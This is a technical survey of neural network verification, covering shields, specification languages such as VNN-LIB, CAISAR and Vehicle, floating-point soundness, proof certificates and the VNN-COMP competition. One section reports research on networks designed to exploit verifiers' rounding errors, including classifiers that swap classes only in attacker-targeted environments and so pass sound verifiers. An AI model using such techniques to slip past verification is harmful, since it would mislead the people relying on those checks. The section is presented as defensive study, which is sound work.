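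Most machines cannot stop instantly. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so a shield that intervenes only when the next step would cause a collision is far too late. It has to treat every state from which braking would fail as unsafe. A control barrier function describes a suitable set of states. It is a barrier function for which, at every safe state, at least one permitted action satisfies the barrier condition. Verifiers can also check that such an action always exists. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* shows that they need only consider the extreme actions, such as full braking and full acceleration.

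A shield relies on the model and on an accurate reading of the state, so its guarantee may not hold on the real machine if either is wrong. A shield also does not show that the machine will do its job. A network that always steers towards the edge of the safe set would keep the cart at 1 forever, which is safe, but the cart would never reach the mark. Proving that the cart arrives still requires a proof about the controller.

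## Saying what should hold: specification languages

A cart's safe positions are easy to write down as −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. A self-driving car has to avoid pedestrians, but nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the camera images that show one. Seshia (2021) raises the same problem for other traffic in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asking how to specify "a car".

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead of its object detector. The requirement "the vehicle always stays more than a certain distance from any object" is precise and does not mention images or labels. It also lets us distinguish the detector's mistakes by their consequences. Seshia describes a simulated emergency braking system in which one misclassification was of no concern and another was a hazard.

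But proving such a property requires a model of everything around the vehicle. Seshia and colleagues concede that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A model that lets other road users do anything would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Specifying the whole system therefore avoids the need to define a pedestrian, but the proof still needs a description of how pedestrians behave and what the camera sees.

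### True or false, better or worse

Formal methods and machine learning also express goals differently. A formal specification is either true or false, while a training objective is a loss or reward that can be slightly better or worse. In the running example, "y stays below 2.5" is a specification, and the amount by which y exceeds 2.5 is a loss.

Seshia sees advantages in both true-or-false and quantitative specifications. True-or-false specifications are easier to combine, because "A and B" holds exactly when both parts hold. If a developer instead adds up rewards for a short trip and a safe distance, a fast enough trip can make up for a near miss. Quantitative specifications suit optimisation, because they measure how badly a network breaks a rule. Under a true-or-false specification, a network that breaks a rule by 0.001 and one that breaks it by 100 both fail, which gives gradient descent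 no direction in which to improve.

Some logics give each formula a number as well as a truth value. If a vehicle must satisfy "the distance always exceeds two metres", the number could be the smallest distance minus two. It is positive when the formula is true, and its size shows how close the vehicle came to breaking the formula.

### Kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues sort network properties into three kinds. One is geometric properties, which depend only on distances between inputs, whatever the inputs mean. Local robustness is the usual example.

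Hyper-properties compare several runs of a network, or several networks, and apply to all inputs, not just those near known examples. Monotonicity is a hyper-property. In the running example, raising x1 while keeping x2 fixed never lowers y. No single run can violate this, so a counterexample consists of two inputs.

Domain-specific properties come from knowledge of the application. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

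Hyper-properties need careful wording. Robustness everywhere means that any two inputs within δ of each other get the same answer. The alarm that sounds when y exceeds 1 fails this for every δ > 0, because inputs just either side of x1 = 0.5 get different answers however close they are. Any continuous classifier that uses more than one label fails it too. A weaker version requires robustness only where the network is confident. For the alarm, one could require that whenever y is above 1.2, the alarm sounds at every input within 0.1. This holds because such a small move changes y by at most 0.2.

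Local robustness can also use a better measure of distance than pixel differences. Seshia defines semantic robustness on a description of the scene, such as the positions and colours of the cars, from which a program renders the image. Two images count as similar if their descriptions are similar, even when many pixels differ.

### VNN-LIB 1.0

Most verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. The network comes in a separate file, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained networks. In version 1.0, the assertions for "y stays below 2.5" look like this:

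```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y0 2.5))
```

X0 and X1 are the inputs, Y0 is the output, and each comparison sign comes before what it compares. The last line negates the property because the file describes a counterexample. Users have to write this negation themselves. If they forget and write `(<= Y0 2.5)`, the verifier will return a harmless input such as (0, 0) as a supposed violation.

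The format is simple enough for every tool to read, but Cordeiro and colleagues find serious faults in it. It can refer to only one run of one network, so it cannot directly express monotonicity. It cannot treat an image as a single object, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in the format, even for a small image of a digit. A file also cannot refer to a dataset, although robustness properties usually concern the images in one.

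The format also has no formal definition of which files are valid or what they mean. Tools came to accept slightly different variants, and nobody could prove that a tool handled the format correctly. ONNX has the same weakness. Its documentation explains convolution, the main operation in image classifiers, in one sentence saying that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output.

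Researchers worked around the limits by changing the networks. Ladner and colleagues describe two examples from the competition's benchmarks. The property in LinearizeNN, the aircraft taxiing benchmark, compares the network's output with a linear function of its input, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that carries the input through to the output and a layer that evaluates the linear function. Another benchmark, ml4acopf, checks whether a network's settings for a power grid respect the laws of electricity. These laws involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not support, so the benchmark's designers built the equations into the network.

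*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that when networks are merged in this way, the verified file is no longer the one that runs in practice. If the merged file contains two copies of one network, the verifier also cannot easily reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

### CAISAR and Vehicle

Two newer languages let people write properties much as they would on paper. In pseudocode close to both, local robustness for a whole dataset is:

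```
robust(image, label) =
  for every change:
    if each pixel of change is between -δ and δ
       and image + change is a valid image
    then for every other label k:
       score(image + change, label) > score(image + change, k)

property: for each i in dataset, robust(image[i], label[i])
```

The length of the definition does not depend on the number of pixels or images. A compiler translates it into the low-level queries and does the negation.

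CAISAR builds on WhyML, an existing language for verifying ordinary programs. CAISAR can handle several networks, and because it translates properties into VNN-LIB, one specification works with many verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues consider its main weakness to be the lack of dependent types, which can contain values. A dependent type can describe "a list of exactly 784 numbers" rather than just "a list of numbers", so before any verifier runs, a compiler can reject a specification that gives a network an image of the wrong size.

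Vehicle has dependent types but connects to fewer tools. It translates one specification into queries for Marabou, a loss function for training, and code for Agda (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, *Vehicle*, 2024). Agda is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs people write step by step. The loss function turns the true-or-false specification into a graded measure of how badly the network violates it. Training on this loss does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the specification, so Marabou still has to check the result.

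### The embedding gap

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate Vehicle on a car that drives along a straight road in a crosswind. The edges of the road are 3 metres from the centre line. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position to within 0.25. A network takes the current reading s and the previous reading p, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

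The proof needs only one fact about the network:

if s and p are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then |c + 2s − p| < 1.25.

Following a single step shows why this is enough. With perfect readings and a steady wind, choosing c = p − 2s would bring the car to the centre line. The errors in the two readings can move it off the line by at most 2·0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, the change in the wind by at most 1, and the network's deviation from this choice of c by less than 1.25. These add up to less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is then within 3.25, so the same argument applies to the next step.

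The network, however, does not receive metres. Like most networks, it works best with inputs between 0 and 1, so the program first converts each reading s to (s + 4)/8. If n and m are the converted values of s and p, the property becomes:

if n and m are both between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < c + 16n − 8m < 5.25.

Marabou can check this with two queries, one for each end of the permitted range, but an engineer can no longer easily see what it means. If someone later changed the conversion to cover −5 to 5 metres but forgot to update the queries, 0.90625 would stand for about 4.06 metres, and Marabou would prove or refute a different statement without warning.

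Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two statements. Proof assistants can reason about roads and wind, but nobody had verified a network of more than a few hundred neurons entirely inside one. Network verifiers can handle much larger networks, but not arbitrary conversion code. In Vehicle, the user writes both the property in metres and the conversion, and the compiler derives the queries. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

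Agda then uses the result to complete the proof about the car, relying on Vehicle's record of what Marabou proved rather than checking the network itself. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the network file, so retraining the network invalidates the proof until someone runs Marabou again. Daggitt and colleagues also proved in Agda that Vehicle's translations for training and for Marabou are correct, but they did not prove this for its translation into Agda.

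They describe the car as a toy example. Vehicle cannot verify properties that Marabou cannot handle, such as those with nonlinear conditions. It is also hard to apply to vision or language, where nobody can state the property even in the problem's original terms.

### Boxes that stand for sentences

The conversion from metres works in both directions, and every number in the permitted range is a possible reading. But when words are coded as numbers, the values between the codes have no meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is either "yes" or "no", coded as 0 and 1. Checking the two cases separately is exact, but the number of combinations grows quickly as such inputs are added. Users therefore usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. A proof still covers both answers, but the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither.

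Whole sentences are harder still. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider chatbots that must admit to being machines when a user asks, as proposed laws would require. People can ask this in countless ways, so one would like to prove that a classifier recognises all of them. Their method, which also produced the competition's safeNLP benchmark, works as follows:

1. Take a question such as "Are you a robot?" and generate variants with the same meaning. Some contain typing errors ("Are you a ronot?"), others have words changed, and a language model rephrases the whole sentence.
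2. Use another language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In safeNLP there are 30 numbers per sentence.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. Prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the label "asks whether this is a machine".

safeNLP has 1,080 such problems, some of which concern requests for medical advice instead. Each classifier has only 128 ReLUs, and verifiers get 20 seconds per problem. The language model that computes the embeddings is not part of the proof, and neither is the chatbot's reply.

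Almost no point in the box corresponds to a sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, about a billion, although only a handful of variants determine its size. A tighter shape would exclude much of this empty space, but computing the tightest convex shape takes far too long in so many dimensions. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the boxes to fit the embeddings more closely.

More seriously, the box can miss sentences that it should contain. Checking whether a particular new question falls inside is easy, but nobody can use the box to list the sentences it covers. Casadio and colleagues estimate coverage by generating new variants and counting how many have embeddings inside the verified boxes. Small cubes around each sentence were easier to verify than large ones but contained few new variants. Boxes built from variants did better on both measures, partly because of their size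 and partly because of their shape.

A box can also contain sentences that it should not. Asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", a language model produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the new sentence's embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label it as asking that question.

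Whether two sentences mean the same thing can also depend on the application. Casadio and colleagues let their program add "not" to questions about chatbots, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still calls for an honest answer. They did not allow this for medical queries, where it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". A verifier cannot check these judgements about language.

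### VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 2.0 (2026) fixes several faults of the first version. Roy and colleagues gave it a formal grammar, types and a mathematical definition of what each query means, and used Agda to check the whole standard for consistency. Queries can now refer to several networks, to networks with several inputs or outputs, and to values inside a network.

Monotonicity in the running example, for instance, no longer requires a merged network. After a line that gives the version number, the main part of the query is:

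```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

Eight more assertions keep the inputs between −1 and 1. Two inputs satisfy the query if they differ only in x1 and the larger x1 gives the smaller output. The line `(equal-to f)` declares that both runs use the same network, so the verifier can reuse bounds. A similar line covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The word `real` lets the verifier assume exact arithmetic, although the running program rounds its numbers.

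Assertions can also multiply variables. A rule about braking distance needs this, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. But the language has no sines or cosines, so the designers of the power-grid benchmark would still have to build their equations into the network.

Defining what a query means was difficult because ONNX has no formal definition and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues list what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list, so a new version of ONNX does not require a new version of VNN-LIB. But the exact meaning of a query still depends on a formal definition of ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

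The table compares the four languages.

| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks in one property | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Formal definition | no | yes, apart from ONNX | yes | yes |
| Short robustness properties for images | no | no | yes | yes |
| Can refer to a dataset | no | no | yes | yes |
| Converts from real-world units | no | no | no | yes |

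VNN-LIB 2.0 still needs separate assertions for each pixel, which matters less if a program such as CAISAR writes them.

Adoption was quick. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in both VNN-LIB 2.0 and the old format. These benchmarks therefore do not test the features that VNN-LIB 2.0 adds. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track do, since they exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Two of these use the ACAS Xu networks, one to check monotonicity and the other to compare networks with the same structure. Verifiers could read most of the new files and used the old format when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers plan to drop the old format in 2027.

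### What the neglect of languages cost

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers concentrated on algorithms and treated language support as "secondary or unimportant". They list five things that better languages could provide: a precise meaning for specifications, a way to bridge the embedding gap, guarantees about the program that actually runs, proofs that a separate program can check, and training from the same specification. No tool they examined offers all five, and α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, offers none. Several members of the group helped develop Vehicle or CAISAR, so they have an interest in the argument, but readers can easily check their table against the tools.

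Verifiers got faster despite the neglect of specification languages. The time needed to verify the ACAS Xu properties fell from days to seconds while researchers used VNN-LIB 1.0 or simpler formats, and a better language would not have tightened the bounds that verifiers compute. A crude format may even have helped, because new tools could support it with little effort.

However, the competition could hardly have revealed the drawback, because its benchmarks contained only properties that the format could express or that somebody had managed to build into a network. Faster verifiers therefore show progress on those properties, but we can infer little from them about the properties people left out.

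Mistakes in specifications have also occurred in practice. The code for the drone controller mentioned earlier contained a mix-up between "some" and "all" in its definition of which states to exclude, so even a verifier that worked perfectly could prove the wrong thing. A readable language would have put that condition on one line, where a reviewer might have noticed the mistake, though people can make the same mistake in Vehicle. No language would have prevented the faulty ACAS Xu property about distant intruders, because its writers specified exactly what they intended.

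Cordeiro and colleagues would prefer a single language for training, specification and proof, but they doubt that researchers would abandon their existing tools for it. In the short term, they recommend keeping those tools and defining precisely what passes between them. VNN-LIB 2.0 does this for the step between a specification and a verifier.

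## When the proof does not hold for the running program

When a verifier reports that a property holds, a user would like to conclude that the program in the aircraft or the car has the property. That conclusion depends on three separate claims:

- The mathematical network, which computes with exact real numbers, has the property.
- The verifier's code is correct, so its answer about the mathematical network is right.
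- The deployed program computes the same function as the mathematical network.

The methods described so far mostly address the network as a mathematical function. Even the automatic soundness proofs for abstraction rules cover only the rules, not the code that applies them.

### The order of addition

Networks usually store numbers in 32 bits, which is enough for about seven significant digits. All whole numbers up to 16,777,216 (2^24) fit exactly, but just above that only even numbers do. The number 16,777,217 is halfway between two numbers that fit, and the standard rule rounds it to 16,777,216. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

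(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

With exact arithmetic, both lines would give 1.

Suppose the property is that this result is positive, which is true in exact arithmetic. A verifier that adds before subtracting gets 0 and wrongly rejects the property. If the verifier subtracts first, it gets 1 and correctly proves the property, but a deployed program that adds first still outputs 0.

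A unit in a real network may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software and the processor. Two machines that run the same network file can therefore produce slightly different outputs. The differences are usually tiny, because trained networks rarely combine numbers of very different sizes. But a property may hold only by a tiny margin, and someone trying to deceive a verifier can make the differences matter.

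### Networks that verifiers pass by mistake

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ignoring rounding error can produce false proofs. They searched efficiently for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claim that a pretrained network was robust around certain inputs. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. The pretrained network is more worrying for an honest developer, because nobody had designed it to make a verifier fail.

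Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, point out that a complete method's guarantee of exact answers assumes a network with unlimited precision and a reliable verifier. They designed networks to exploit rounding errors in a complete verifier's mixed-integer solver, so that the robustness it computed differed from the networks' actual robustness. Verifiers that propagate bounds and allow for their own rounding do not have this weakness.

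In 2025 researchers published classifiers that swap their two classes when run in an environment an attacker has targeted, but appear normal elsewhere. The researchers proved that every sound verifier they knew of gives misleading results for these networks. The verifiers' results are correct for the mathematical network, but the deployed program computes something else, so checking the verifiers' code for bugs would not help.

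Most of these demonstrations require somebody to design the network to exploit the verifier, so they matter most to a buyer who relies on a verifier to check a supplier's network. Developers who verify networks they trained themselves are more likely to run into small rounding errors where the network barely satisfies a property, or ordinary bugs in the verifier.

### What SoundnessBench found

Ordinary bugs can go unnoticed for some time. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. According to Zhou and colleagues, these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in Marabou's use of an external solver. Comparing the tools' answers could not have exposed the mistake, because no tool had found a counterexample.

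SoundnessBench avoids this problem because its designers planted the counterexamples. The next table shows how many of the 206 planted cases each verifier wrongly reported as proved, with a limit of 100 seconds per case.

| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
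| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were caused by a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so when it moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

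Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence that their answers are correct if they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use different search methods, but they returned the same false answers because both got their bounds from the same library.

The zeros in the table are not strong evidence of soundness either. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou do not support the vision transformers, so they were tested on 20 fewer planted cases. A verifier that proves little also has fewer chances to prove something false. PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary instances for networks with one convolutional layer, while α,β-CROWN proved 45% when splitting on units.

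### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

By Ladner and colleagues' count, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the regular track that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Incorrect, or no valid counterexample | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
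| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

These figures count badly reported counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they do not show how often a tool claimed to prove something false. Much of Agate's total comes from a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. The organisers accepted none of its counterexamples but counted 254 of its proofs as correct. NeuralSAT's 94 could also include real counterexamples that it reported badly.

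A low count also does not prove that a tool is sound. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and can report that a property holds when the outputs it has checked suggest no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the organisers counted 204 of them as correct. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof is not penalised if nobody finds a counterexample. The organisers plan to explore using known answers for the benchmarks that have them.

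Vibecheck, which an AI coding agent wrote in two months, is not in the list of errors. That is encouraging, but the same caution applies.

### When is a counterexample valid?

One checks a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output, but rounding complicates even this. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions for a violation only to within a fixed tolerance, so a true property could appear false.

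In the running example, the alarm sounds when y exceeds 1. Take the input (0.8, 0) and δ = 0.29998. Every permitted input then has x1 of at least 0.50002, so y is at least 1.00004, the alarm sounds, and the property is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (0.5, 0) would also count as permitted, and the alarm does not sound there. One tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

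The 2026 rule requires the input to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that claimed a proof lose points.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised.

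This excludes (0.5, 0) from the example. But a tool could submit (0.50002, 0), where y is 1.00004. That is close enough for the wrong answer to earn ten points, the same score as a tool that proves the property.

Under a stricter rule, a tool could lose points for a genuine counterexample whose output falls just on the other side of the limit when ONNX Runtime computes it. Ladner and colleagues call their rule a compromise.

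No tolerance can settle these cases, because the reference output is rounded too. On a different processor or version of ONNX Runtime, the output for the same input might fall on the other side of the limit. Fixing the version lets the organisers repeat their result, but does not make it the exact output of the mathematical network. A counterexample can therefore be valid for a particular program even though the property holds for the mathematical network.

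### Rounding outwards

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes its intervals slightly wider. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 then becomes the interval [16,777,216, 16,777,218]. Subtracting 16,777,216 gives [0, 2], which contains the true answer, 1.

PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for floating-point rounding on CPUs. They do not make this claim for GPUs, which PyRAT can also use. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, so the guarantee may not cover all of its results there.

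Outward rounding makes the bounds correct for the mathematical network, but not necessarily for the deployed program. If the verifier subtracts before adding, no step needs rounding and it gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for exact arithmetic. But the program that adds first still outputs 0. Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model the rounding in the running network as well as in its own calculations.

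One way to do this is to allow for every possible order of addition. Whatever the order, the rounding error in a 32-bit sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1)/2^24 × (the sum of their absolute values).

For the three numbers in the example, the allowance is about 4, so the verifier would report [−3, 5], which contains both 0 and 1. The allowance is much smaller in more typical cases. For a unit that adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 10, it is about 0.0006. But the allowances carry over from each layer to the next, so the bounds become looser in deep networks. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. If a developer stores the weights in 8 bits to make the network fit on a phone, the phone computes a different function, and the verifier has to analyse that function instead.

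### Proofs that another program can check

Bugs in the verifier need a different remedy. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer of "holds" usually comes with no evidence. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, note that verifiers can exceed 20,000 lines of code and that bugs in them are inevitable. In proof-carrying code, an older idea from program verification, a program comes with evidence that it is safe. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) applies this idea to systems that contain networks, and describes verifying a mature network verifier directly as close to infeasible. It is more practical to have the verifier record its reasoning in a proof certificate and to check the certificate with a much simpler program, called a proof checker. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, one then has to verify only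 the checker.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proof certificates to the Marabou verifier. Each certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's search. Each fork splits a ReLU into its active and inactive states, and each leaf contains evidence that its case has no counterexample.

For y < 2.5 in the running example, a counterexample would need y ≥ 2.5. If both ReLUs are active, five equations describe the network:

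1. z1 = x1 + x2
2. z2 = x1 − x2
3. y = r1 + r2
4. r1 = z1
5. r2 = z2

The evidence for this case can be as short as the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which gives one multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its number, adds the results and cancels terms, which leaves y = 2·x1. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. They play the same role as the multipliers in a dual bound.

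The full certificate has three leaves:

| Case | Multipliers for equations 1 to 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | y = r1 + r2 ≤ 0 + 2 |
| First active, second inactive | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | y = x1 + x2 + r2 ≤ 1 + 1 + 0 |
| Both active | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | y = 2·x1 ≤ 2 |

The first row uses the fact that r2 is at most 2. This fact depends on how a ReLU works and does not follow from the equations alone, so the certificate includes it as a lemma. The lemma comes with a list of multipliers showing that z2 is at most 2, and the name of the rule that turns this into a bound on r2. The checker accepts only rules from an agreed list.

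The checker also confirms that the tree starts from the right problem and that every fork covers both states of a ReLU, so it would detect the error if Marabou had skipped the middle case. It does no searching, and its arithmetic is more stable than the verifier's because it never divides.

### What proofs cost

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 problems about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou proved the property in 113 of them, and producing the certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average. Checking a certificate usually took much less time than solving the problem.

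The 5.7% overhead looks small partly because it probably excludes the time lost by turning off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds. The proof-producing version could not yet record the reasoning of those methods. Marabou also simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, so the checker could miss a bug in that step.

Of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates, 77 failed the check, affecting 16 of the 113 problems. Isac and colleagues passed each failed leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in less than 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's answers were therefore right on these leaves, although its evidence was wrong. General-purpose solvers are too slow for whole networks, but the result suggests that they can handle the few small cases where a fast verifier's arithmetic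 fails.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. The size depends on the number of splits, and there may be no general way to keep proofs small. If every true property of a ReLU network had a proof of polynomial size that a program could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Some proofs can still be shortened, because the same result can have several proofs of different lengths. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to do this.

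Proof certificates are still far from routine. Isac and colleagues' method applies to verifiers that use the simplex method, while the fastest tools rely on bound propagation. Duong and colleagues have since presented a system for generating and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require certificates, but its organisers list this as a longer-term goal. Certificates would be especially useful for tools such as Vibecheck, because users would not need to trust code that no person wrote.

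### Checking the checker

The original checker for Marabou's certificates is a C++ program, so it could have its own bugs or rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Their version uses exact arithmetic, and they could prove properties of the checker in the same system that runs it.

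The 2024 version had a proof only for its core, and full soundness was left to future work. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reported a full proof of certificate correctness.

Certificate checking will need more mathematics to cover other kinds of guarantee. Marabou's certificates need only linear arithmetic and case distinctions. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* points out that checking probabilistic guarantees would require formal libraries for probability theory, and that guarantees about machines in motion may need proofs about differential equations.

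### Networks inside a proof assistant

Even a perfect checker confirms only the certificate's claim, which is normally about the mathematical network. Relating that claim to the deployed program requires a precise definition of what the program computes, which VNN-LIB 1.0 and ONNX did not provide.

*TorchLean* (2026) defines networks inside Lean, a proof assistant like Agda. A user can run a network and prove theorems about it from the same definition. TorchLean supports both exact and finite-precision arithmetic, so a user can state separately that a calculation gives 1 with real numbers and 0 with rounded ones, and prove how the two results are related. It can also check certificates from bound-propagation methods such as CROWN. *FloatLib* (2026) adds verified floating-point arithmetic to Lean, which proofs about rounded calculations need.

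TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, but this requires calling code outside Lean. It marks these calls, so users can see which parts of the calculation their proof does not cover. They still have to trust that the outside code adds and multiplies as the Lean definition assumes, or verify that code separately.

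## Competitions, meetings and shared tools

In late August 2017, about 40 researchers from machine learning and formal methods, the branch of computing that proves things about programs and machines, met for most of a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts small computer science seminars. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Formal Methods* reports the organisers' view that the two communities "have rarely intersected". Each community gave the other a tutorial so that everyone would share a vocabulary. The organisers also changed the seating at each meal, with roughly equal numbers from the two communities at every table.

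Most of the nine session topics fell outside network verification, such as using machine learning to find proofs and generating programs from examples. A joint panel with a seminar on floating-point programs discussed rounding problems in machine learning software. Three years later, Jia and Rinard used such problems to obtain false proofs.

Researchers working specifically on neural network verification met in 2019 at a spring symposium of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence association. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, grew out of this meeting and was first held in 2020.

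ICML then hosted workshops on formal verification in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 workshop brought together many of the communities. The invited speakers included Gagandeep Singh, who developed DeepPoly, Suman Jana, from the security group behind ReluVal and Neurify, and M. Pawan Kumar, who had helped to propose branch and bound as a unified view of verification. Somayeh Sojoudi spoke about optimisation and Changliu Liu about robotics. In one poster, Stanley Bak and Dung Tran applied control methods to the ACAS Xu networks that had made Reluplex known, and concluded that compressing an early prototype of ACAS Xu into neural networks "is unsafe" when the aircraft is followed over time.

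Two posters on the 2022 programme describe what are now competition benchmarks, one on networks inside databases and other computer systems, and one on realistic distortions of images. A third introduced a rule that PyRAT uses to split inputs. Six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition come from teams with at least one member on the 2022 programme. Of the 33 participants Schloss Dagstuhl lists for its 2017 seminar, only Matthias Hein is also on that programme, with a poster on making randomised smoothing sound in floating-point arithmetic. The seminar may have helped less directly, since Martin Vechev attended it and later developed DeepPoly with Singh.

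The *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, held at ICML in 2023, had eight invited speakers and was again meant to attract people "from diverse backgrounds". The competition's results are now presented at the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which takes place alongside CAV, a leading conference on computer-aided verification. In January 2026 the organisers also ran a half-day lab at the AAAI conference in Singapore, where they taught newcomers how to run a verifier and propose a benchmark.

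### Who pays

Much of the money comes from government agencies, some of them military. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge funding from the US Air Force, five grants from the US National Science Foundation, and support from the German Research Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. As its name suggests, the DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, is about systems that combine neural networks with explicit reasoning and come with some assurance about their behaviour. The National Science Foundation has also held a workshop on the science of safe AI.

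Safe Intelligence, a startup in this area, and MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, helped pay for the computers in 2026.

### How the competition works

Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related problems with a time limit for each. The limits normally add up to no more than six hours. Proposers supply a script that generates problems from a random seed, so developers can tune their tools to a type of problem without seeing the exact problems in advance. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does.

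Networks come in ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB. The organisers run the tools themselves on rented machines, and each team picks one of three machine types that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, while the other two have fewer cores and a graphics processor. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

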